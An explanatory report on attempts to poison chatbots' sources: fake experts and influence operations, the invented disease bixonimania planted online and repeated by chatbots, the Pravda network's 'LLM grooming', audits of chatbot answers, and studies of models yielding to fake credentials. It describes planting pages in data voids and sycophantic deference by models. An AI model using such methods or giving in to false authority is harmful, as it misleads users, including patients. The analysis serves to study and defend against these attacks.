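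The institute denies being a front. It says it operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps an open library of important works on sovereignty, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. A library might explain why the site contains other people's articles and the names of dead authors, but not why it credited a food scientist with a migration study or named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the institute's denial is unsigned and that the institute names no founder or leader.

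It remains unclear who runs the institute. OpenAI's account records connect its promotion to Russia, but OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how those people, the institute and the Russian operators were related.

The posts typically got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The operators' Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but they also covered German, American, French, Polish and Turkish politics, and only some mentioned the institute. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of the third category on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a campaign spreads. That category covers campaigns on several platforms with some signs of reaching a real audience.

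View counts may understate a think tank's influence, though, because it can reach people who never see its posts. Šlerka reports that the sovereignty index and several of the institute's studies reached reputable media and academic texts. Readers who find the index there have no reason to suspect a connection with Russia. The citations will also remain after the social media accounts are gone.

The operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting platforms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which cites Meta. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) calls a Russian network's invented people "full-stack synthetic personas". They had AI-generated portraits, videos, biographies and research articles. Someone who looked up such a persona's publications to check that the expert was real would find some.

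### Seven columnists who did not exist

The Burke Institute needed people to visit its own website. An Iran-based operation that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 published in other people's outlets instead. OpenAI named it Bogus Bylines, after the seven fictitious writers it used. Most of them claimed to be American freelancers with an interest in human rights and conflict. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, describes how the operators prepared each article:

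1. They gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked how well it met a particular outlet's submission guidelines.
2. ChatGPT suggested changes, which the operators could approve.
3. They asked for a covering email to the editor and sent in the article.

Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) adds that the operators wrote their instructions in Persian, used VPNs and mainly approached small and medium-sized online outlets. The first known article appeared in July 2025, and the pace increased in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States. By October the seven names had appeared on almost 100 articles. Mina puts the number of outlets at more than a dozen. *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Washington Post report, gives at least 20.

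One of them was the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, which in September 2026 ran a column about the cost of the war by "Ervin B. Hoskins". Its publisher, David Adlerstein, had received the column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had been sending him articles for years. He thought it suited his readers and did not check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had not known who he was either. The portrait beside the column came from OpenAI's image tools, according to the company's verification service.

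A quick search would not have exposed Hoskins, who had accounts on four social networks and earlier columns on Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. Daily Kos later pointed out that his columns there were on a community platform, where users can publish without the editing that staff writers receive. A column on that platform shows only that somebody opened an account, but it looks like a credential on a list of previous work. Each publication made the next one easier, even if no editor had checked the author.

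Warning signs had appeared before the Florida column. Transparency information on Hoskins's social media accounts pointed to activity in Iran, and Meta had removed his Instagram account in August. Another of the seven names, Michael Harrison, had come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. These warnings were on social media, but Adlerstein was relying on PeaceVoice.

OpenAI thinks a commercial firm probably ran the operation for a client. Mina points out that the columns' arguments were not necessarily false. An honest American could have made the same case against the war, and an editor who checked only the facts might have found nothing wrong. The columns deceived readers about who was making the argument, and a reader might give a fellow American's warning about the cost of the war more weight than the same warning from a firm in Iran.

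### Motives, disguises and evidence

| Case | Likely motive | Disguise | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in British newspapers | Links that help a business rise in search results | A name, a portrait and a job with the business | Reporters searched for the person and questioned the company |
| Invented EFF staff | Cheap content | A real organisation's name | The organisation knew its own staff |
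| Burke Institute | Making a pro-Russian view look scholarly | Real scholars' names and copied articles | ChatGPT accounts, copied text and scholars' denials |
| Iranian columnists | Political influence, probably for a paying client | Invented freelancers with earlier articles and social media profiles | ChatGPT accounts |

The motive affects how much work goes into the text. An agency that only needs a link can send out hundreds of similar tips, but a political operation gains little unless someone takes its argument seriously. That may be why the Iranian operators adapted each column to an outlet's rules, and why the Burke Institute filled its website with real scholarship.

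Asking the named expert works well when somebody has borrowed a living person's name, as the scholars' denials showed, but not when the expert is invented, because whoever created the persona can answer. It is then more useful to ask somebody else, such as the expert's supposed employer, though a company that benefits from the deception may not admit it. Global Work and Travel admitted it, but Nicolaou's profiles all led back to the shop that listed her.

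OpenAI had evidence that no newspaper could have obtained: the language of the instructions, the use of VPNs and the requests to remove signs of Russian authorship. Hindawi similarly had access to reviewers' files that outsiders could not see. Without such records, investigators may identify a fake but not the person behind it. In 2025 Wired and Business Insider deleted articles published under the name Margaux Blanchard that were probably AI-generated, but it was unclear who or what had produced them.

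However, an AI company sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's models had not written the Burke Institute's articles, and the company found the institute because its promoters used ChatGPT for social media posts. Operators who run a downloadable model on their own computers leave no records with its developer. OpenAI's reports may therefore be most informative about operators who chose convenience over privacy.

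### What is known about training corpora

None of these investigations shows that the material entered a training corpus or changed a model's outputs. Press Gazette studied newspapers, and OpenAI studied how people used ChatGPT.

There is some evidence that people want to reach models this way. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and European sanctions. The files include plans to influence both people and chatbots through fake think tanks and reference sites modelled on Wikipedia. One think tank, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", summarised a real paper on European energy and added a conclusion about political and economic crisis that is not in the paper.

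*Projects 2026*, a translation of one of the files, sets monthly targets for four think-tank websites. Each was to publish 50 reworked reports from respected institutions, six original articles and two original reports, so about 86% of the output would be other people's research. A separate project for a German reference site aimed at "training" six AI platforms on its edited articles. The file includes no explanation of how this would be done. An outside firm cannot train a commercial chatbot directly, so the word may refer to getting the chatbot's search tool to read the articles, or to pasting them into conversations.

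These are the firm's own targets, and a contractor has good reason to sound ambitious. Neither the translated file nor Baker and Bengani's account mentions the Burke Institute. The similar use of other people's research is weak evidence of a connection, because copying is an obvious way to fill a website.

Some of these cases are too recent to be in some models' training data. Olmo 3, the model whose developers described their whole process, learned from web crawls up to December 2024. Several years of tips from MyJobQuote's experts and at least some of Santini's quotations were online by then, so a few could be in its corpus. Those crawls cannot include the Burke Institute's website, which was not registered until February 2025, or the first known Iranian column, which appeared that July. A corpus built from 2026 crawls could contain both.

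Most of the articles on the Burke Institute's website would add little false information to a corpus. The original migration study may well already be in the corpus, so the copy adds only the wrong author. Software that removes duplicates might keep either version. The sovereignty index is a bigger concern because the institute produced it itself. Blocking the institute's website would not remove the ranking from the newspapers and academic texts that cite it.

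Meta says it filters its training data to exclude content from known influence operations. Such a filter can act only on operations that somebody has exposed, and the Iranian columns had been appearing for about 15 months before OpenAI named the seven writers. It would also need to work on individual articles, because the Port St. Joe Star is a real newspaper, and blocking the whole site over one column would also exclude its honest local reporting.

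## The invented disease bixonimania and models' trust in credentials

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, put it online and questioned chatbots about it. The word had not existed before, so if a chatbot produced it before the user mentioned it, it must have come from the planted pages or from something that copied them. Reporters who expose a fake expert, by contrast, usually find the articles first and can then only guess whether a language model learned from them.

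She had the idea while teaching medical and psychology students, few of whom knew where language models get their data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she expected models to give weight to universities, and to give individual researchers more weight than companies. She therefore invented a university and a researcher to work there. The disease attributed to him supposedly turns people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She meant the name to warn doctors, because "mania" is a psychiatric term that would not be used for an eye condition.

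### From a blog post to a medical journal

Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in Nature in April 2026, and most later accounts draw on his article. The order of events helps explain how the disease got into the chatbots' answers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The team publishes a post about bixonimania on the blogging site Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Reported date on which Microsoft's Copilot describes the disease as real |
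| 26 April 2024 | A first paper on the disease goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | A second paper goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal Cureus publishes an article that cites the May paper |
| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The May paper is marked as withdrawn |

Both papers were *preprints*, which authors put online before peer review. They appeared on Preprints.org, a free server run by the publisher MDPI. The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser".

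The April preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes software that supposedly recognises the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy. In the next sentence, the team calls this an impressive feat, "as this entire paper is made up". In the acknowledgements, the team thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. It attributes its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery".

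The May preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial in which "fifty made-up individuals" spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks. Its title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design", where RCT stands for randomised controlled trial and "r-BS design" is a joke.

Other clues require some knowledge of the subject. Both preprints define blue light as 500–700 nanometres, a range from green to red. The May preprint sorts participants into Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but dermatologists number the real types I to VI.

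Osmanovic Thunström thought that people, at least, would notice clues this plain. Anyone who read a whole preprint probably would have, but neither abstract includes the admission that the paper is made up. The April abstract gives the 92% accuracy and estimates that the disease affects 1 person in 90,000, and it contains no jokes. The May abstract has the odd skin types and the wrong wavelengths, which a layperson could easily miss. Upworthy's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* places the admission near the beginning of the paper, but it is in the results section. A search tool that fetched only the abstract would not have retrieved it.

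The server could also have caught the jokes. Its record for Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024) shows that it received the April preprint on 15 April and approved it on 25 April. The May preprint went from submission to publication in two days.

### The citation in Cureus

The disease then reached a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) is a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM) at a teaching hospital in northern India. One sentence in the discussion describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the May preprint.

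That sentence supports one of the study's results. Patients with mild dark circles reported about 3.1 hours of screen time, compared with 6.6 hours for those with severe ones. A disease in which blue light darkens the eyelids would help explain this difference. None of the measurements depended on the invented disease, but a reader looking for a cause would have found it offered as one.

It isn't known how the three dermatologists found the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström sees the citation as a sign that researchers use references from AI tools without reading them. That may be right, but they could also have found it through an ordinary search. Upworthy reports that the disease appeared on Google Scholar, and the preprint's title includes "periorbital hyperpigmentation", a term that a specialist in dark circles would search for. Either way, anyone who read as far as the methods section would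 have come across the fifty made-up individuals.

Cureus retracted the article after 16 months. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the article had three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease, and the editors no longer trusted the "accuracy or provenance of the work". The authors disagreed with the decision.

The notice does not identify the other two references. One may be a history of the concept of stress, which the article cites for a sign of thyroid disease on the eyelids. A reference that nobody can have read is evidence about how carefully the authors prepared the rest of the article, and the editors could not easily check the patients' records. Those are reasons to retract a study of 250 patients over three references, although doing so may seem harsh when the notice doesn't allege that any of the data were false.

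Alex Ruani, who studies misinformation at University College London, told Nature that "we're doomed" if the scientific process can't filter out papers like these. One article is too little evidence to conclude that it can't. Reviewers elsewhere may have stopped other manuscripts that cited bixonimania, as Osmanovic Thunström hopes, and nobody would have heard about those.

### Where the chatbots' answers came from

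Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several answers that Nature collected from April 2024. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

If the reported date of Copilot's answer is right, neither preprint can explain it, because the team submitted the first one two days later. The only planted material online at the time was on Medium. The April preprint's references include a second Medium page, which the team claims to have visited on 30 March, so there may have been two posts by then.

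The date also makes it much more likely that the post reached Copilot through retrieval than through training. In her Scientific American interview, Osmanovic Thunström explained her plan in terms of the web archive Common Crawl. For a post of 16 March to reach Copilot that way, crawling, filtering, training and release would all have had to happen within four weeks. Olmo 3 came out about a year after its developers' latest crawl. Retrieval required only that Copilot find the post through Bing, which it could use to search the web before answering.

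Some of the chatbots' answers may have had no source at all. A model asked about a disease it has no information on may simply answer as if the disease were real. Copilot could have made up its remark that the condition is intriguing and rare in this way. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence of a source, because nobody could guess that detail from the name, although a user could have supplied it in the question.

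The best evidence comes from conversations in which the user never mentioned the disease. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she began by describing pink eyelids, and the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled those out and said she had spent a lot of time at a screen and was considering blue-light glasses. After suggesting several other conditions, the chatbot named bixonimania. A model would hardly invent the same word by chance, so it must have had access to planted text. But she had to steer it a good deal, and the published accounts don't give the number of such conversations the team held or how often they ended this way.

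A few additions to the design would have settled more:

- Asking about another invented disease that the team had never put online would have shown how often chatbots play along with a made-up name.
- Asking the same questions with web search switched off would have separated training from retrieval.
- Posting a similar disease without a university or a named researcher would have shown whether the credentials made any difference.

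The estimate of 1 in 90,000 could also have served as a marker. If the blog posts did not include it, a chatbot that repeated it must have drawn on the April preprint or a copy of it.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the Cureus article led models to present the disease as real more confidently, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, since a search would have returned a journal article as well as blog posts. But companies also replaced their models and changed their search tools during those months, and no comparison separates the effect of the citation from the effects of these changes.

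Bixonimania is an extreme case of a *data void*, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the search results. A false claim about diabetes is outnumbered by thousands of accurate pages, but when Copilot answered in April 2024, one team had produced every page about bixonimania.

### What later models answered

Chatbots kept presenting the disease as real for some time. Upworthy describes screenshots in which Copilot and Gemini still called it a "recently" proposed or described condition. After Nature's report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers.

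The corrections are poor evidence that models have become better at spotting fake papers. Anyone who searches for bixonimania now finds news articles about the hoax and an encyclopedia entry that calls it fake, so a chatbot can give the right answer just by repeating them. Training data that includes web pages from 2026 will contain the explanation many more times than the original posts. To test a newer model, researchers need to invent another disease and avoid publicising the hoax until they have finished.

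### The ethics of planting a disease

The team put false medical information where patients could find it, without the consent of the people who might receive it. The April preprint claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after two weeks with blue-light glasses. A person with an infection who heard this from a chatbot might have bought glasses and waited.

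Osmanovic Thunström answers that the team prepared carefully. It consulted an ethics adviser, physicians and patients, and tried to make both the disease and its publication as harmless as possible. She wrote on LinkedIn that the experiment had "very high guardrails", and that she had worried about taking the blame for something so controversial. She also warned on Scientific American's podcast that others could use the same method maliciously. That risk is a reason to demonstrate the method first with a silly disease.

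The jokes are a weaker safeguard than they look because they protected only people who read the preprints. Someone who asks a chatbot about sore eyes sees only its answer, and no chatbot is known to have repeated the reference to the USS Enterprise. None of the accounts describes a patient who came to harm, but nobody was in a position to count such patients.

The length of time the material stayed up is harder to justify. The team had its answers from chatbots in April 2024 but left the preprints online for almost two more years. Ending the experiment that spring would have spared the Cureus authors a retraction. The team would not have learned that peer reviewers could also fail to notice the disease was invented, but it did not know in advance that it would get that finding.

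The notice on the May preprint, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), is dated three days after Nature's report and gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason for the withdrawal. The April preprint has also been taken down. Osmanovic Thunström now keeps the papers where people can read them but crawlers can't. This doesn't remove copies that crawlers made earlier.

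### Changing only the credentials

The team attributed its disease to an author with two doctorates and a university affiliation because it expected these credentials to make models more likely to repeat the claim. It is unknown whether they had that effect. If Copilot's answer really came before the preprints, a post on a site where anyone can publish was enough to produce it. To test the effect of credentials, researchers need to present the same claim with different sources. They can do this by editing a *prompt*, the text a user gives a model, which is much easier than planting pages and doesn't mislead patients.

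*Who Endorsed It?* (January 2026) tested how models respond when somebody endorses an answer. The models made more errors as the endorser's claimed rank rose. Comparing ranks is more informative than comparing an endorsement with none. A model might repeat a wrong answer merely because the prompt mentions it, but that wouldn't explain why errors increase with the endorser's rank.

The label does not have to name a person. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026), a note attributing a false answer to a "verified source" changed between 45% and 88% of the trivia answers that models had previously got right, in seven of the eight models tested. Because the models had already answered these questions correctly, ignorance does not explain the changes. At those rates, a model that normally gets 80 questions in 100 right would get only 10 to 44 right, assuming that the notes corrected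 none of its mistakes.

Such a note is a few unverified words that anyone can type. The model has no way to check them, whereas a newspaper reader can at least telephone an expert's employer.

Medical questions are closer to the bixonimania case. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) examines *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. In one version of the test, the model first answers a medical question without any pressure. The user then objects with a false claim, sometimes backed by invented sources:

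| Version | Evidence the user cites | How the user objects |
|---|---|---|
| No source | None | "I don't think that's right" |
| One source | A recent study in an invented journal | "I respectfully disagree" |
| Several sources | Leading experts who all agree, and guidelines from an invented organisation | "I have to strongly disagree" |

The table also shows that the user becomes more insistent as the evidence increases, telling the model in the last version that it really needs to reconsider. If a model gives in more often in that version, the reason could be the experts, the guidelines or the firmer tone. A fairer comparison would include a user who strongly disagrees and cites nobody.

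Another version of the test largely avoids this. The user states the false claim and its source at the start, before the model has answered, and the tone hardly changes between a prompt with a source and one without. This version also removes the pressure on the model to change its answer. A model might accept a claim attributed to an invented journal before it has answered but reject the same claim afterwards, or it might do the reverse.

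The experts in the last version should add very little in any case, because all the model's information about them comes from one user, much as Goldman's guru speaks for his followers.

In all these prompts, the only evidence about the source is a label or a user's word. A chatbot with a search tool often finds several pages that disagree, and *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026) tested models on such conflicts. Its results are a better guide to questions about diabetes than to questions about bixonimania, because in 2024 no page disputed that bixonimania existed.

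### When deference makes sense

A model that ignored credentials would do worse on many questions. A hospital's page about drug doses is more likely to be right than an anonymous comment, and Goldman's layperson would be wise to prefer it. Whether deferring to a credential makes a model more accurate depends on how often the credential is fake and how good the model's own answer would have been.

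Let a be the model's accuracy without help, r the accuracy of genuine experts, s the accuracy of fake ones, and f the share of credentials that are fake. Always accepting the expert's answer gives an accuracy of (1 − f) × r + f × s. This is better than the model's own accuracy when

f < (r − a) / (r − s)

Suppose that genuine experts are right 95% of the time and fakes 10% of the time, because whoever invents them usually wants to mislead. These numbers are made up, but they show how the limit moves:

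| Model's accuracy without help | Deferring helps if the share of fakes is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 94% | 1% |

A weak model can benefit from trusting a source whose credentials are often forged, but a strong model benefits only if nearly all the credentials are genuine. Press Gazette found apparently fake or untraceable experts in 9.6% of its sample of tabloid articles. At that rate, and with these accuracies, deferring would help the model that is right 80% of the time and hurt the one that is right 90% of the time. A model that became more knowledgeable but no more sceptical could therefore be hurt by continuing to defer.

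Because the trivia experiment began with correct answers, which an expert could not improve, it could detect only the harm done by deference. To measure the benefit, researchers would also have to attach true notes to questions that the models got wrong. A model that accepted mostly the true notes would be using its own knowledge to judge the source, while one that accepted true and false notes equally often would be gullible. Even so, changing up to 88% of correct answers is hard to defend, since a model should often be sure enough of a trivia answer to resist a two-word label.

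The models had no knowledge of their own about bixonimania to rely on. Many real diseases are so rare that only a handful of papers describe them, and a newly discovered one may have a single preprint. A chatbot that rejected every condition with so few sources would fail the patients who have those diseases. The text of the preprints was a better warning than the small number of sources, because a model that read to the end would have found the authors' admission that they had made everything up.

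### What prompts can't show about training

In these experiments, the model's context includes both the claim and the credential when it answers. This resembles retrieval, so the results are a reasonable warning about search tools. They are much weaker evidence of how the same sentence would affect a model during pretraining, when it appears among billions of other documents.

A model might learn that blue light darkens eyelids without retaining who said so, in which case a fake professor would be no more effective than an anonymous blogger. Or it might learn more readily from text that looks scholarly, perhaps because such text usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. Editing a prompt can't distinguish these possibilities, because the model has already finished training.

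The prompts also don't show where deference comes from, because pretraining and post-training could each produce the same changed answer. A model may have learned deference in pretraining, from the many documents in which people accept what a professor tells them. It may also have learned it in post-training, if developers reward the model for following the documents it receives or for agreeing with users.

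To test directly whether credentials have an effect during training, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same false claim, attributed to a university professor in one corpus and to an unnamed blogger in the other. They would then question both copies with web search switched off and no source in the prompt. If the copy trained on the claim attributed to the professor repeated it more often, the credential would have had an effect during training.

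## The Pravda websites and what chatbots repeated

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that automatically copy Russian state news, translate it and present it as news for particular countries. *Pravda* is Russian for "truth", but the sites don't belong to the Russian newspaper of that name. Some researchers believe the network's main purpose is to influence chatbots, which would make it poisoning on a very large scale.

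VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024). Its older sites covered local news in Russia and Ukraine. The day after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the network began to target occupied parts of Ukraine, and later Western countries. In *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted more than 150 sites and over 80 languages. The sites' top five sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. In 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Tigerweb, the company in Crimea that operates the network, but the sites are still online.

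On 3 February 2026, for example, 20 of the sites reported that President Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". The story came from a short article by a local Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and it probably never happened.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, said in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That number seems to come from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. In that report, it is an estimated yearly rate, not a count. The group found that ten randomly chosen sites published an average of 213 articles each in 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled this up to 97 sites and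 a full year. More than half the articles in the sample came from the Serbian-language site, and without it the same method gives about two million a year. But the sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

In April 2025, DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* (2025) reported a direct count of more than 3.7 million articles to date. At the American Sunlight Project's rate, about 900,000 of those would have been published in the first three months of 2025. The total for 2024 was therefore probably well below 3.6 million, unless the count missed many articles.

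### Who the sites are for

Hardly anyone seems to read the Pravda websites. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. The sites' home pages linked to 67 Telegram channels, at least half of which had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, their pictures overlapped, and their machine translations contained mistakes such as "BRIKS" for BRICS. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was software, including the crawlers that collect text for large language models (LLMs). It named this tactic "LLM grooming". It also noted that the Pravda sites first appeared in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

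The low traffic is good evidence that the sites have failed to attract people, but weaker evidence that their operators weren't trying to. Automated copying is so cheap that an operator can keep running sites with almost no readers. Search engines use crawlers too, and a site built to appear in Google's results could look much the same as one built to enter a training corpus. The American Sunlight Project itself considered two other motives, both involving human readers. The operators may want to make sure people come across the material somewhere, and to make it more believable by repeating it in several places.

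DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) gave a simpler explanation, that reposting helps Russian outlets reach more people and get around sanctions. The EU began restricting RT and Sputnik in March 2022, but a copy of an article at another web address may stay available when an internet provider blocks the original. By April 2026, DFRLab had concluded in *Pravda in the pipeline* that the network was "almost certainly" intended to shape language models' answers.

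The clearest statements of intent to influence AI come from operators other than those behind the Pravda sites. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who produces propaganda in Moscow, is known for his own network of fake local news sites. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Social Design Agency, a separate firm from Tigerweb, also mentioned chatbots in its leaked plans. There is fairly good evidence that the Pravda sites are meant mainly for software to read, but it doesn't show whether the operators had chatbots or search engines in mind.

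### Three audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested whether the network's claims appeared in chatbots' answers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes the audit, which used 15 false stories the network had spread. According to The Decoder, the stories dated from April 2022 to February 2025, and the ten chatbots tested included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about each story in three ways. The "innocent" question was neutral, the "leading" one assumed the story was true, and the "malign" one imitated someone trying to produce disinformation.

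The chatbots gave 450 answers. They repeated the false story in 33.55% of them, debunked it in 48.22%, and gave no real answer in the remaining 18.22%, according to the AI Incident Database.

In October 2025 the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published an audit that found a much lower rate. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They took five questions from NewsGuard's report and wrote three about false claims that major news outlets had debunked. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, including some about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim, including 14 from Gemini.

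The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies websites that spread disinformation, commissioned an audit that found far more repetition. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, repeated such claims in about seven in ten answers.

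| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, each asked about in three styles | 450 | Repeating the story | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 questions, from widely debunked claims to very obscure ones | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |

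GDI's rate is high partly because of how it scores answers. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry. It added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts this answer as repeating the claim, though it records the warning separately. Alyukov and colleagues would probably have counted it as not supporting the claim.

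Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. Those are about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. A single test can be misleading, because Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes over eight attempts.

### How the questions affect the result

An audit's overall rate is an average over the questions its authors chose. Alyukov and colleagues also counted how often the chatbots cited a Pravda site, and the totals differ sharply by type of question:

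| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 questions) | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| NewsGuard's questions (5) | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| Obscure details from Pravda stories (5) | 160 | 20 | 13% |

The chatbots never cited Pravda when asked about widely debunked claims, but they cited it in one in eight answers to the obscure questions, so the overall rate depends on the mix of questions. The 416 answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 13 questions asked 32 times each, and only three of those questions were about widely debunked claims.

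Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support a false claim. About a third of the rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which still gives it more credibility than it deserves.

The obscurity of the questions can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 failures in the later audit had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the failure rate for those questions would have been only 13%. Some of the rest may come from the malign questions, which made up a third of NewsGuard's test and may have been rarer among the five that Alyukov and colleagues reused. The two audits also tested different chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. They add that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring scheme, so outsiders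 could not tell how much each of these choices mattered.

NewsGuard's other audits suggest that the 33% may have little to do with Pravda. *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) covered false claims in the news generally, and 11 chatbots repeated them 30.9% of the time. Sadeghi (2024) also found a rate of about a third for stories from Dougan's network. If chatbots repeat about a third of whatever false stories NewsGuard asks about, a similar rate for Pravda's stories is weak evidence that the network influenced the chatbots.

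The network only copies stories, so a chatbot could have picked up the same story elsewhere. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained readers labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages. Most results that supported a Russian propaganda narrative were on sites outside a blocklist of known propaganda outlets, and some were on mainstream sites. To trace a claim to Pravda, an auditor needs a link to one of its pages or a detail that appeared nowhere else.

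*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that chatbots cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, out of about 28,700 sources listed across all topics. Roughly three quarters of the 130 were tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda.

### Filling a data void

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. If reliable outlets have written nothing about a laboratory in Armenia, for example, a chatbot's search tool may find only Pravda articles. Some data voids arise by accident. After a gunman killed people in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before officials had released much information. Others are created deliberately, as with bixonimania.

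When a topic is poorly covered online, a single page can be enough to influence a chatbot's answers. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 such topics and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their pages appeared in 31% of the answers. When a chatbot used or cited one, it gave a warning only 26.8% of the time. Sceptical questions helped only slightly.

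This result makes the Pravda network's size seem less important for retrieval, since one well-placed page might work as well as a million. But a network that publishes millions of pages will fill many voids without aiming at any. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids, because it copies everything its sources publish. They may be right about the operators' intentions, but a user who asks about an obscure topic can get a Pravda story either way.

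Chatbots do much better when somebody has already checked the claim. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each story, and no malign ones. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a historic site that Russia had shelled, all six rejected the premise.

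NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story, so the chatbots may have had corrections to find. GDI chose claims that mainstream outlets had barely covered, which probably explains much of why its results look so much worse. NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, counting how often a chatbot failed to challenge a false story at all and how often the only relevant links on the first page of search results repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, so the choice of product may matter as much as the question asked.

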